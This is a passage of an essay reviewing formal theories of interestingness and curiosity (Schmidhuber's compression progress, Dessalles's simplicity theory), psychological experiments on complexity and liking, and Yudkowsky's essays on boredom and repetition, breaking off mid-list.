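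Computing π also takes time. Schmidhuber offers a version of C that adds the logarithm of the running time, so halving the time lowers C as much as saving one bit. A running time of a billion steps would add about 30 bits, which makes almost no difference here.

The alternation offers no reward to adults, who already know about repetition. But a learner new to repetition would save nearly a million bits by discovering it, slightly more than by discovering the formula for π. Schmidhuber can accept this, since simple repetitions do seem to fascinate babies, but it means the size of the reward doesn't show how deep a discovery is.

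The reward also depends on how much data there is. If the history contained only 1,000 digits of π, a 2,000-bit program would save nothing, so this observer would get no reward for finding the formula. A mathematician who already knew most of what goes into the formula would need far fewer than 2,000 bits for it. A small regularity in ten years of traffic-camera footage can therefore earn more reward than a brilliant one in a sonnet, and an agent could get a huge reward from an encrypted stream if it received the key later.

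### Dark rooms, noise and the value of curiosity

Schmidhuber's main argument for compression progress rests on two extreme cases. An agent sitting in the dark receives perfectly predictable data, and one facing white noise receives data it can never predict. Both are boring, but simplicity alone would favour the dark room and surprise alone would favour the noise. Compression progress is zero in both, so an agent that maximises it will leave either. This is a good argument against using simplicity or surprise alone, but it doesn't establish that compression progress is the right measure, because learning progress and information gain give the same results in these cases.

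In the 2010 paper, Schmidhuber raises the dark-room objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that agents act to make their predictions come true. Friston and his colleagues knew of the objection, which is that such an agent should retire to a dark room and cover its ears. Schmidhuber's own measure of beauty has a similar problem, since total darkness has about the shortest description of any view. He deals with this by comparing only patterns that the observer already classes as comparable, such as one face with another, which is a sensible restriction but not part of the formula.

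Schmidhuber argues that a designer, or natural selection, would have reason to give a learner this drive because food and other outside rewards are rare, and a learner that already knows the regularities of its surroundings can find them faster. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help in predicting the future, but concedes that one can always construct an environment in which curiosity makes an agent do worse. His argument therefore supports curiosity as a means to other things in favorable enough environments, and leaves open whether satisfying it is good in itself.

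The formula also requires the learner to keep its whole history. Schmidhuber calculates that a brain could do this. If half of its synapses stored 6 bits each, it would have room for about 100,000 bits per second over a lifetime, roughly the data rate of a film. This shows only that the capacity might exist. His own artificial systems used only parts of the history to save computation, so none of them computed the reward exactly as he defines it.

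### From gravity to jokes

Schmidhuber uses the theory to explain science, art, music and humour, and he supports some of these applications much better than others.

Schmidhuber has a real argument that compression progress explains what scientists value. Newton's law of gravity fits into a short piece of code, and it shortens the record of every falling apple. Einstein's theory shortens the record further by accounting for small deviations from Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery, which fits the way scientists praise theories that explain a lot with a little. But he gives no evidence for his further claim about motives, that physicists who aren't pursuing outside rewards are just following their drive for compression progress.

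Schmidhuber's account of music predicts that a listener choosing the next song will avoid one that has just played ten times in a row, because there is nothing more to learn from it. The listener will also avoid a song whose rhythm and tonality are completely strange, because there is nothing in it they could learn soon. Berlyne's theory that people like moderate complexity would predict much the same. But Schmidhuber's theory adds that the preferred song should change as the listener learns, and it doesn't need the fixed ideal ratio of order to complexity that Birkhoff and his successors looked for. As support, Schmidhuber says that people who have studied Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music tend to appreciate it more than people who haven't. The theory predicts this, but people who enjoy the music are also more likely to study it.

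Schmidhuber illustrates the theory with his own drawings. He drew a woman's face on a simple geometrical grid, and a butterfly and a vase from a fractal pattern of circles, after hundreds of failed attempts. He reports, without giving numbers, that some observers find the face beautiful and that people who understand how he made the second drawing tend to like it more. He also uses the theory to explain why many people prefer faces like their own. His explanation is that they see themselves in the mirror every day, so the prototype from which they encode other faces drifts toward their own. This could be true, but most people spend far more time looking at their families and colleagues.

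Schmidhuber's treatment of humour is also an illustration. The joke is that biological organisms are driven by the "Four Big F's": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The first three words lead the listener to expect another F, and an unexpected word takes extra bits to record. Once the listener connects "mating" with the missing word, the whole line takes fewer bits to store, and in Schmidhuber's account this saving is the fun. The account explains why an arbitrary last word, such as "Tuesday", wouldn't be funny, but not why someone who notices that all the bus numbers on their street are multiples of three, which also saves a few bits, doesn't laugh. To turn the illustration into an argument, Schmidhuber would have to estimate the savings for many jokes and many dull remarks and show that they are larger for the jokes.

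The 2008 paper describes its explanations as informal and its evidence as anecdotal. It proposes an experiment in which people would try to predict sequences with hidden patterns and rate their enjoyment as they improved. If the theory is right, enjoyment should peak when people's predictions are improving fastest and vanish when the predictions become perfect or stop improving.

### Interest as a forecast

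Compression progress measures what a learner has already gained, but people often call something interesting because they suspect there is more to find. In the conference slides *Position*, Schmidhuber and Herrmann therefore define interestingness as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". Herrmann and Schmidhuber's 2026 paper examines when past progress can predict future progress.

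A single string x represents both a learner's knowledge and a new object, because an object can be interesting by shedding light on what the learner already knows. The learner describes x using a model, which picks out a set of strings, and an index, which identifies x within that set. For example, if a string of a million binary digits contains exactly 700,000 ones, a model that states this takes a few dozen bits and leaves an index of about 881,000 bits. Longer models usually bring no benefit, because each additional bit in the model saves just one bit in the index. Occasionally a longer model captures a real regularity and reduces the total length, which counts as a breakthrough.

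Suppose that the last breakthrough came with a model of m bits, and that the learner has since considered models of up to t bits without another. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call t − m the stagnation length. For two of the three priors they study, they prove that

P(further breakthrough) ≈ 2^−(t − m)

up to a factor that grows as some power of the string's length. The expected amount of further progress falls in the same way.

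The proof works by counting strings. If the shortest description of a string has k bits and m of them describe structure, the other k − m bits are arbitrary, so roughly 2^(k − m) strings have that form. Each additional bit of structure therefore halves the number of strings. Strings with a late breakthrough have a lot of structure, so they are rare.

The theorem has limited practical use. For a million-bit string, even the first power of the length cancels about 20 bits of stagnation. The stagnation length is also measured in bits, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert it into running time using the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, and they accept that most of the running times involved are physically impossible.

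The result also depends on the prior, an assumption about how likely each string was to begin with. The length prior treats all strings of the same length as equally likely. The algorithmic prior assumes that randomly typed programs produce the strings, which makes strings with short programs more likely. Suppose that the current best description is 100 bits longer than the longest model considered so far. Under the length prior, a further breakthrough would save about 2 bits on average. Under the algorithmic prior, a breakthrough is about 99 times as likely and would save about 50 bits on average, so the expected progress is nearly 2,500 times as large. The speed prior also penalises programs that take long to run, and under it the expected progress is practically zero.

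Because the theorems concern impossible running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the idea on three simple computing systems. They ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps, and recorded when shorter but slower programs produced an output that a longer program had already produced.

- A 2-tag system repeatedly deletes two letters from the front of a word and adds letters to the end according to the first letter deleted. They ran about 120 million of these.
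- Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each of which is 0 or 1, by a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. They ran about 34 million starting patterns on a ring of 512 cells.
- Brainfuck is a programming language with eight commands, of which they used seven. They ran about 2.3 billion programs of up to 11 commands.

In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average, and more remained under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior. Estimates under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where hardly any programs finish quickly. The agreement between such different systems is encouraging, but the objects studied are the outputs of tiny programs, and a symphony or a scientific field may behave differently.

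In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theorems, the recency of the last breakthrough matters, but the number and size of earlier ones make almost no difference. They expect this to fail for living things and the weather, where each discovery tends to uncover new puzzles and a long record of progress is a reason to expect more. They also discuss the objection that a good judge of what is promising looks at the content of a problem as well as the learning curve. They reply that knowing the content amounts to having a better prior. That may be correct, but a prior that contains what an experienced biologist knows about promising problems would be very long, so the criterion would no longer be simple in any useful sense.

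The paper concerns what a learner can profit from, and makes no claim about what humans value.

### Events that are too simple

Simplicity theory, which the French cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles developed, uses description length without any learning. According to Dessalles (2008), in *Simplicity Theory*, an event is unexpected if it is simpler to describe than to generate. Its unexpectedness is

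U = C_w − C

where C_w is the length of the shortest set of instructions by which the world, as the observer understands it, could have produced the event, and C is the length of the shortest description that singles the event out.

Suppose ticket number 131072 wins a raffle with a million tickets. Picking one number in a million takes about 20 bits. Most people also need about 20 bits to describe the number, so for them U, the difference between the two, is close to zero. Somebody who recognises it as 2 to the power 17 might need only 10 bits, which makes U 10. Dessalles converts U into a probability with the formula p = 2^−U, which gives about one in a thousand when U is 10. These are probabilities as they seem after the event, and he accepts that they don't add up to 1.

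If all three strings had come from a fair coin, each would have taken a million bits to generate. The coin tosses also take a million bits to describe, so they would be unremarkable. The alternation takes very few, so it would be astonishing, and π would be equally astonishing to anyone who recognised it. If the alternation came instead from a machine that prints 0 and 1 in turn, it would be as easy to generate as to describe, and U would be close to zero. Surprise also depends on how the observer thinks the string was produced, but an observer certain they came from a fair coin would find all three strings equally surprising, at a million bits each.

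Dessalles and Schmidhuber explain people's interest in coincidences differently. In Schmidhuber's theory, a coincidence is interesting only if it lets the observer compress the past better, so a pure fluke should be dull once the observer has classed it as a fluke. Dessalles's theory allows a fluke to be fascinating because it is so simple when it ought to have been complicated, which seems closer to the way people tell each other about coincidences. But his formula has no term for improvement, so it can't explain the pleasure of gradually getting better at juggling, one of Schmidhuber's favourite examples. The formula also depends on both how the observer thinks the world works and what the observer can describe briefly, which gives anyone who applies it a lot of freedom.

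Dessalles does not think that structure is enough to explain interest. In *Simplicity and Emotion* he adds a term for what an event means to people, so that the total intensity is

E = E_h + U

E_h is the emotional weight of the kind of event, which Dessalles notes is higher for the death of people than for the death of dogs or mice. French journalists have a rule of thumb that a disaster further away needs more victims to be equally newsworthy. Dessalles explains that distant places take more bits to specify, which lowers U, so E_h must be higher to compensate.

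He applies the same idea to a story about a roof tile that fell on a parked car. The story is most intense for the car's owner on the day of the accident, and it loses one unit of intensity for every bit needed to specify somebody else or an earlier date. If the victim is one of the listener's eight closest friends, the loss is about 3 bits. If the victim could be anybody in a city of a million, the loss is about 20 bits. The formula explains why these two listeners react differently, but it assumes that people mind having their cars damaged.

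## How well the measures predict what people find interesting

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how liking depends on complexity and familiarity, and much of their work responds to a theory that Daniel Berlyne published in 1971. According to Berlyne, complex and unfamiliar things raise arousal, and people enjoy a moderate level of arousal most. Liking should therefore rise with complexity up to a point and then fall, forming an upside-down U. *Harmonic Structure Predicts the Enjoyment of Uplifting Trance Music* quotes Berlyne's view that repetition has a similar effect. A strange and complicated piece of music should be unpleasant at first, become pleasant as the listener gets used to it, and eventually leave the listener indifferent.

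Berlyne's theory is only partly formal. *Examining Complexity across Domains* points out that he thought brightness, intensity and what a thing means to people also contribute to arousal. But he treated properties such as complexity as the main causes, and most experimenters have varied those.

### Fifty studies out of fifty-seven

*Back to the inverted-U for music preference* (Chmiel and Schubert, 2017) sorted 57 studies of musical taste, spanning 115 years, by whether their results fitted Berlyne's curve. Fifty did, two did not, and five had mixed results.

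This support is weaker than it looks, because the tally ignores effect sizes and counts a match to only part of the curve as a fit. If liking only rises with complexity, the pieces may all have been too simple to reach the peak, and if it only falls, they may all have been past it. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings* argues that Berlyne's theory has poor predictive validity because nobody can determine where the peak lies. It also mentions some evidence that, for pictures, the relation is closer to a straight line after controlling for familiarity.

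Experiments with pictures have found conflicting relationships between complexity and liking. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* cites studies in which liking rose with complexity, studies in which it fell, and studies in which it rose and then fell. The results may differ partly because researchers measure complexity in different ways. *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics* lists measures including the number of elements in a picture, the size of the compressed image file, the fractal dimension and the density of edges. Another reason may be that people rate different things. In *Berlyne Revisited*, Marin, Lampatz and colleagues (2016) set out to test whether the shape of the relationship depends on which kind of pleasure people rate, such as beauty or pleasantness, though none of these is quite the same as interest.

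The average can also hide what individuals do. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) had 30 people rate computer-generated greyscale images, then grouped the people by their ratings. The average followed an inverted U, but it blended different individual curves. One group liked the images less the more complex they were. Suppose one person rates a simple, a medium and a complex picture 5, 4 and 1, and another rates them 1, 4 and 5. The averages are 3, 4 and 3, which form an inverted U even though neither person's ratings do. *Sweet spot in music* also found an inverted U for its listeners as a group, but the curve was hard to see in some individuals' plots.

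However, the curve seems fairly stable, at least in music, and is not just an accident of averaging. *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* found that ratings of a melody shifted with the other melodies around it, while the relation between liking and predictability hardly changed.

It is less clear that the stable preference is a taste for learning. *Less is more* reports that people tend to like images that take the visual system less energy to process. It suggests that the inverted U could come from a balance between this energy use and the benefit of being stimulated. Such a balance could produce the curve even in a viewer who learned nothing.

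### What infants look away from

Experiments on infants have a great advantage over most of these studies because the experimenters calculated the complexity of every event before looking at the babies' behaviour. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animations. In each one, a box opened repeatedly, sometimes revealing a toy. The chance of finding the toy varied between animations, and each animation stopped when the infant looked away for a second.

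Kidd and colleagues used a simple statistical learner to calculate how surprising each opening was. The learner starts with a probability of 1/2 that the toy will be present and updates it after every opening. Once the toy has appeared four times in a row, the probability that it will appear again is 5/6. Another appearance then carries about 0.26 bits of surprise, and an empty box about 2.6 bits.

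The infants were least likely to look away from events with around 1.25 bits of surprise, which corresponds to a probability of 42 per cent. The effect was small after adjustment for how long the infants had already watched. An event one standard deviation more or less surprising than average made an infant 5 per cent more likely to look away, a result that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The effect was stronger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes. There, the same difference in surprise made an infant 31 per cent more likely to look away if the model used to calculate surprise ignored the order of events, and 43 per cent more likely if it took account of which toy had come just before.

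These results count against surprise as a measure of interest, since infants also turned away from the most surprising events. The results are also hard to explain by information gain. For the same learner, after four appearances in a row, a fifth shifts its beliefs by about 0.02 bits, while an empty box shifts them by about 0.5 bits. An infant seeking as much information as possible should have found the empty box far more interesting. A defender of information gain could answer that real infants consider other hypotheses, such as that the box is random, but would then have to specify those hypotheses in advance.

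Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid spending effort on events that are already known or can't be learned. This idea resembles learning progress. However, the experiments did not measure whether the infants learned anything, and Kidd and colleagues leave the question of how the preference affects learning to later research.

### Surprise and uncertainty in music

A sudden silence is more striking in a steady march than in a piece that has already stopped and started several times. Researchers on musical pleasure therefore distinguish how surprising a note is from how uncertain the listener was before hearing it, which they measure as the entropy of the possible next notes.

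Suppose a model trained on melodies gives one note a 90 per cent chance of coming next and another note 10 per cent. The uncertainty is low, at about 0.5 bits, but if the unlikely note comes, it carries 3.3 bits of surprise. In another passage the model might give one note a 30 per cent chance and seven others 10 per cent each. The uncertainty is then about 2.8 bits, but the most likely note carries only 1.7 bits of surprise.

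In 2019, Gold and colleagues compared surprise and uncertainty with how much people liked a range of real melodies. According to the same team's later paper, *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, liking followed an inverted U, even when people heard the melodies several times. Listeners preferred surprising music when their uncertainty was low and unsurprising music when it was high. Cheung and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure*, applied the same two measures to the chords of pop songs and found that pleasure depended on the combination of the two.

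The interaction is valuable because a single curve for complexity would not predict it. Gold's team explains it through learning: listeners realize from a surprise in a predictable passage that they have more to learn, and from a correct guess in an uncertain passage that their guess was worth something. The explanation is plausible, but its second half describes a reward for being right rather than for improving, because a listener who had finished learning could still enjoy a correct guess.

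If compression progress drives liking, the peak of the curve should move toward more complex melodies as listeners learn the simple ones. The curve's persistence doesn't show whether its peak moved. In another experiment, reported in *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert played five pieces ten times each to 94 people over three weeks. Preference peaked at moderate ratings of complexity and unusualness, but it rose steadily with familiarity. Under Schmidhuber's formula, familiar music should have lost much of its interest, though he could reply that liking is closer to what he calls beauty.

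In *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* (2025), beim Graben proposes that the pleasure of a chord depends on how it updates the listener's beliefs, which resembles information gain. The model's output agrees qualitatively with the ratings that Cheung and colleagues collected. Because the model came after those ratings, ratings of new music would be a better test of it.

### Choosing what to learn

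*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested learning progress directly, using data from 382 adults who played an online game about four families of monsters. In each round, players chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether they were right.

Three of the families followed rules of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, a monster with a big flame might like fries, while one with a small flame might like salad. The fourth family's tastes were random, so nobody could learn them. Everyone practised on each family for 15 rounds and then played 250 more rounds, choosing freely among the families. The experimenters told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

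The players who expected a test spent 37 per cent of their time on the random family, compared with 25 per cent under an even split, presumably because they were getting it wrong and expected questions about it. The players without a goal spent 23 per cent of their time on it and favoured the easiest family, at 33 per cent. On average, neither group behaved much like Schmidhuber's agent, which would master the easiest family, abandon the random one and move on to whichever family it was still getting better at.

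Ten and colleagues then fitted each player's choices with a formula that scored each family on two quantities. One was the share of correct guesses in the player's last 15 rounds with that family. The other was learning progress, measured as the difference in that share between the earlier and later of those rounds. For more than 70 per cent of players, this formula fitted better than random choice or a formula with only one of the quantities.

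Recording 250 random choices among four families takes 500 bits. The fitted formula reduces this to about 350 bits on average, so about 70 per cent of the unpredictability remains. After a penalty for its extra parameter, the formula with both quantities saved an average of about 16 bits more than each player's next-best formula, which is a real improvement but a small part of the total.

Players differed widely in how much learning progress influenced their choices. On a normalised scale, its average weight was 0.08 among players without a goal and 0.06 among the others, while the standard deviation between players was about 0.64 in both groups. A large minority must have had negative weights, so they tended to leave families on which their scores were changing. Of the players whose choices did follow learning progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35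 per cent of those who mainly sought out families they were getting wrong. Learning progress is therefore a good guide for someone who wants to learn, and some people seem to use it without instruction.

Other experiments support this conclusion and suggest that novelty matters too. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments containing noisy but learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making progress, and they chose the next one partly by how much progress they expected and partly by how new it looked. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in 102 four-year-olds who guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. The children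 who cared more about progress also learned better.

Researchers still disagree about what the formula should be. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the size of a change in performance should count whether the change is up or down, so that a learner would investigate a task on which it had suddenly got worse. They say that new experiments are needed to distinguish between the existing versions. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that the effort people expected an answer to require did not affect how curious they were about it. Schmidhuber's formula, however, treats interest as a rate, so an answer that takes twice as long to reach should be half as interesting.

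### Boredom in a guessing game

*Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (Geana, 2015), a Princeton doctoral thesis, probably contains the closest experiment to the one Schmidhuber proposed, though participants rated their boredom rather than their enjoyment. They guessed the next number a machine would produce, from 0 to 100, and earned more points the closer they came. They played 24 games of 30 numbers each and gave ratings regularly throughout. There were three kinds of game, and comparing them separates the effect of surprise from that of learning progress.

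| Kind of game | Surprise | Learning progress | Average boredom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the answer in advance | None | None | 80 |
| Any number is equally likely | High throughout | None | 63 |
| Numbers cluster around a hidden average | Falls as the player learns | Some | 41 |

People were least bored in the games where they could learn something. If they simply liked surprise, they should have been least bored in the random games. Boredom ratings in the random games also changed as learning progress would predict. They started near those of the learnable games and ended near those of the games that displayed the answers, perhaps because players needed several rounds to discover that there was nothing to learn.

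The fit is worse late in the learnable games. By then players had a good idea of the average and almost nothing left to learn, but they remained less bored than players who could see the answers. Geana attributes this to the rating slider, which people tend to move only a little at a time. It could also be that guessing a number is more fun than copying one, whether or not the player is improving.

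Geana reports that changes in prediction error accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in boredom (R² = 0.58). She calculated this figure from averages of games grouped by the size of the change. Averaging removes most of the differences between people and between games, so the formula would probably explain much less of one person's boredom in one game.

A second experiment shows that boredom affects what people do as well as what they report. The participants (24 of them, judging from the reported statistics) could press a button to leave a game and start another. The games that displayed the answers paid best, because anyone could score perfectly. People still left them about as soon as they left the random ones, giving up roughly one or two dollars over the session, and stayed longest in the learnable games.

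### What the formulas leave out

In Geana's third experiment, 40 students spent 20 minutes on the same gambling task, choosing repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. They knew from the start what they would do afterwards. Those who were going to watch a YouTube video rated the gambling task as significantly more boring than did those who were going to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. Everyone had the same things to learn from the task, so a formula calculated from the task and the learner's progress would miss this difference. To account for it, the formula would need to include what else the person could be doing and how attractive that was.

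The most obvious thing the measures leave out is subject matter. Kidd and colleagues used neutral objects and varied which toy appeared with which box, so that the toys would not influence the result. They acknowledge that inborn preferences can dominate what infants look at, and give faces and speech as examples of possible biases. Their method isolates the effect of surprise well, but it can't show how important surprise is compared with a mother's face. In adults, *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning* found that people learned unpredictable melodies just as well when they liked them. It notes that liking plausibly also depends on familiarity, imagery, memories and personal associations.

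Expertise changes how much complexity people prefer, as any theory that includes the observer would predict. In *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords*, Witek, Matthews and colleagues found different patterns of liking in the two groups. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reports the change its title describes. These findings fit compression progress, but they also make it harder to test. A researcher who doesn't know what a listener has already learned can place the peak in liking at almost any level of complexity, so researchers can derive firm predictions from the theory only for laboratory tasks that are new to everyone.

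Personality matters too, though how much is unclear. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* notes that people vary greatly in how much they explore, and that this variation may be related to traits such as impulsivity. It also warns that researchers can confuse the mechanisms behind exploration if they look only at group averages. The conflicting weights in the monster game suggest that this is a serious problem.

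There is little evidence on whether these findings hold across cultures. *Atonal Music* points out that most neuroscience research on musical pleasure has used Western music in major and minor keys. Such music sets up strong expectations that a composer can break, which suits a theory based on prediction. The four-year-olds in the hiding game lived in the Netherlands and were mostly white and middle-class. An inverted U found in these studies could be universal, but they can't establish that.

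The results don't give a single figure for how much of human interest formal measures explain. In the monster game, where the choices involve only cartoon monsters and food, the measures leave about 70 per cent of the unpredictability unexplained. The share that depends on content is likely to be larger in ordinary life, where people choose between things as different as a football match, a letter from a friend and a book about bees.

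### From ordinary cases to extreme ones

All these experiments cover a narrow range. In the infants' first experiment, each animation lasted at most 60 seconds, enough for about 30 openings of the box. Under the model, the most surprising event possible at that point is an empty box after an unbroken run of toys, which carries about 5 bits. A random black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels carries 10,000 bits. The curve that fits the infants' behaviour between 0 and 5 bits can't reliably predict interest in the image, because curves that agree closely over that range can differ greatly beyond it.

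*Emptying rooms* (Chmiel and Schubert, 2018) tested whether Berlyne's theory holds for extreme music. Participants heard one moderately unusual piece and one extreme piece once a week for three weeks. Ratings of the moderately unusual piece fitted Berlyne's curve, but ratings of the extreme piece did not. In 32 per cent of cases, an individual's ratings of the extreme piece stayed near the bottom of the scale each time, whereas Berlyne's theory predicts that repetition will eventually make such a piece more pleasant. His defenders can say that three hearings were too few, but they could use the same reply to dismiss almost any result of this kind.

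Duration poses a similar problem. In the second experiment with infants, each successive animation made an infant about 3 per cent more likely to look away, even at the same level of surprise. Kidd and colleagues treat this as fatigue and call it small compared with the effect of complexity, but compounded over 32 animations it more than doubles the chance of looking away. The curve can't be assumed to hold over a whole day, because the relation had begun to weaken within a single session.

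Learning progress has the same limitation. The monster game offered rules that many players mastered within 250 rounds, and Geana's players had one average to discover in each game. Neither experiment included a task on which people could improve very fast for years at the expense of everything else, so neither shows whether such a task would stay interesting for that long. The experiments do support a description of one component of interest: over short periods, with fairly neutral material, many people tend to prefer things that are neither fully predictable nor hopelessly random, and some are drawn to whatever they are getting better at.

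## Boredom and what counts as repetition

The preference for whatever one is getting better at becomes a criterion of value when applied to a whole life. An activity is then worthwhile only while it still teaches something new. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, defended a version of this criterion in a series of essays about what people should do if they had almost unlimited time.

His test case comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer, a man who lives on as a computer program, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Earlier, he studied the brain for 67 years, then wrote more than three hundred comic operas, then proved new results in group theory. Each pursuit absorbed him completely because he had altered his mind to make it do so. A supervising program, his exoself, gives him a new vocation at random intervals.

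In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky (2008) finds the passage horrifying. He could imagine carving one table leg if he could learn something non-obvious from it, but Peer learns nothing from his latest leg that he hadn't learned from the earlier ones.

This is not quite true. Suppose that Peer's first leg took ten hours and that every doubling of his experience cut the time by 10 per cent. By now he would have doubled his experience 17 times, a leg would take him about 97 minutes, and carving one more would shorten that by about five thousandths of a second. On these assumptions he would never completely stop learning. A criterion that only requires an activity to teach something would therefore let him carve forever. It also has to measure how much he learns per hour and compare that with what else he could be doing.

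Yudkowsky took the passage to imply that Peer had run out of better things to do. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the exoself picks tasks at random and the table legs happened to come after harder ones. The novel's wording favours the commenter. That reading also makes Peer a cleaner test, because if something is wrong with his life, the reason isn't a shortage of things to learn.

Yudkowsky doubts that such a shortage would ever arise. The first Rubik's Cube a person solves can teach general ideas, such as parity and the "operator", a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. The second Cube is less exciting because those ideas are no longer new. Learning therefore uses up fun, but it also makes previously impossible problems solvable. For example, group theory is easier to invent after solving the Cube. He cites the running times given by the Busy Beaver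 function as suggestive evidence that deep insights never run out. No single program can compute them all, so each larger size of program seems to involve some new kind of behaviour.

These running times are also a problem for the criterion. Someone who studied them would always have something new to learn, but Yudkowsky concedes that a reader might not find this an exciting way to spend eternity. One commenter couldn't see why solving another irrelevant mathematical problem was better than turning another table leg. So either learning something new isn't enough to make an activity worthwhile, or some lessons are worth more than others and the criterion gives no way to tell which.

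### Breathing, reasoning and one level of a game

A month later, Yudkowsky raised the opposite difficulty himself. Breathing teaches an adult nothing, but nobody should get tired of it. A physicist making a run of discoveries also shouldn't get tired of changing her beliefs to fit the evidence and decide to believe whatever she reads on an internet forum. But people should get tired of playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever, even if the colour of the pixels changes slightly each time.

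*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) proposes that novelty matters only at a middle level. Very low-level things, such as breathing, have so few variations that people can't avoid repeating them, and more interesting activities depend on them. Very high-level things, such as thinking, leave an immense range of possibilities open even when they stay the same, and are connected to people's identity or values.

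This rule gives the right answers for his examples, but its condition about identity and values isn't formal. One of his examples of a high-level thing to keep is valuing sentient minds rather than paperclips. A mind that valued paperclips instead could have the same structure, so applying the rule requires knowing what the mind values.

A commenter named Emile suggested replacing the two exceptions with one. People don't get bored with something that is only a means to something else, such as jumping in Mario, and this covers both breathing and the mechanics of thought. The rule is simpler, but someone who sorts parcels only for the wages may be extremely bored. As an alternative, Emile suggested that people don't get bored with what they do unconsciously. This fits the parcel sorter better, but it has trouble explaining people who meditate on their breathing every morning for decades. Boredom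 also seems to depend on meaning, which neither rule mentions. Danckert (2023) holds that whether people can engage with a task depends at least partly on whether they find meaning in it, so two people sorting the same parcels could be bored to different degrees.

Tea is harder to fit into Yudkowsky's scheme. *Book Review*, an essay on Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, quotes his suggestion that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may have lost none of its value. People can easily avoid tea, little else depends on it, and few regard it as part of who they are, so the scheme puts it in the middle, where repetition ought to be boring. A defender of the criterion could reasonably say that it applies to interest and not to enjoyment, which Bostrom also treats as separate. But then an activity can be worthwhile without teaching anything.

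### Choosing a standard of similarity

No two table legs have the same grain, and no two attempts at a Mario level involve exactly the same button presses. To classify either as repetition, we need a rule that ignores some differences and counts others. The obvious way to formalize this is to measure how much has changed.

Suppose the game's screen is 256 pixels wide and 240 high, or 61,440 pixels in total. The table compares three changes to the screen. Its third column gives the number of bits somebody who already has the old screen would need to record the new one.

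| Change to the screen | Pixels changed | Bits to record it | What a player has to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel becomes one shade darker | 61,440 | A short instruction | Nothing |
| A coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes one shade darker | About 30,720 | About 61,440 | Nothing |
| One block, 16 pixels square, moves into the way of a jump | At most 512 | A short instruction and about 16 bits for the positions | How to get past the block |

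Counting changed pixels ranks the changes in almost the reverse of the order a person would, since the only change that matters to a player alters by far the fewest pixels. Description length handles the uniform darkening better, but it gives the coin tosses an enormous novelty score. A more careful version would count only the part of the description that captures structure, and so exclude the coin tosses as noise. But it would rate the darkening and the moved block as similarly small changes, even though only the moved block creates a new problem.

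The last column matches how most players would judge. By this standard, two activities are the same to the extent that doing one leaves less to learn from the other. Yudkowsky relies on something like it when he says that many problems contain the same lessons. The standard can be formalized by measuring how much less progress a learner can make from one activity after doing the other. It explains why a second Rubik's Cube is less exciting even though the puzzle has about 43 quintillion positions and the scramble is almost certainly new.

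But this standard works only because the table is based on the assumption that the player is trying to finish the level. Claude Monet painted about 25 canvases of stacks of grain, changing the light each time but hardly varying the subject. Somebody learning to paint can learn from those differences in shade. The same kind of change counts as repetition in the game because it teaches the player nothing about finishing the level. A formal rule can calculate which lessons are left once somebody has specified the task, but the choice of task depends on human purposes.

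Whether an activity counts as repetitive also depends on the level at which it is described. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious version of Deep Blue, the chess computer, that enjoys every game because the opponents and positions are always new. Then it gains the ability to watch its own program run, and sees itself evaluating positions, sorting the branches and extending the best one by a move, again and again. Its games are as varied as before, but at the level of the program it has only ever repeated the same procedure. Yudkowsky calls this a nightmare, not a prediction, and points out that he already knows the general rule for updating beliefs and still isn't bored with learning. He argues that a mind could reasonably disregard repetition at that level when deciding what is boring. This is sensible, but nothing in the program determines which levels to disregard.

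Yudkowsky accepts that other creatures might count different things as repetition. Aliens with a narrower idea of sameness might be delighted by each new shade of pixel. Others might be so easily bored that they would look at one day in one human life and not bother with the rest. Their civilisation would look chaotic to humans, because nobody would stay with a game long enough to become good at it. Neither kind of alien would necessarily be mistaken about how similar two things are.

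### Why an ideal optimiser would not share human boredom

Yudkowsky argues that we can't avoid this choice by deriving boredom from rationality. Every agent has to divide its time between exploiting the best option it knows and exploring others that may be better, but he argues that this would not make every rational agent get bored at about the right rate.

1. People value a steady supply of mid-level novelty for its own sake. Evolution may have given them boredom because it made them explore, but they now want novelty whether or not it leads to anything, just as they enjoy sex when they use birth control.
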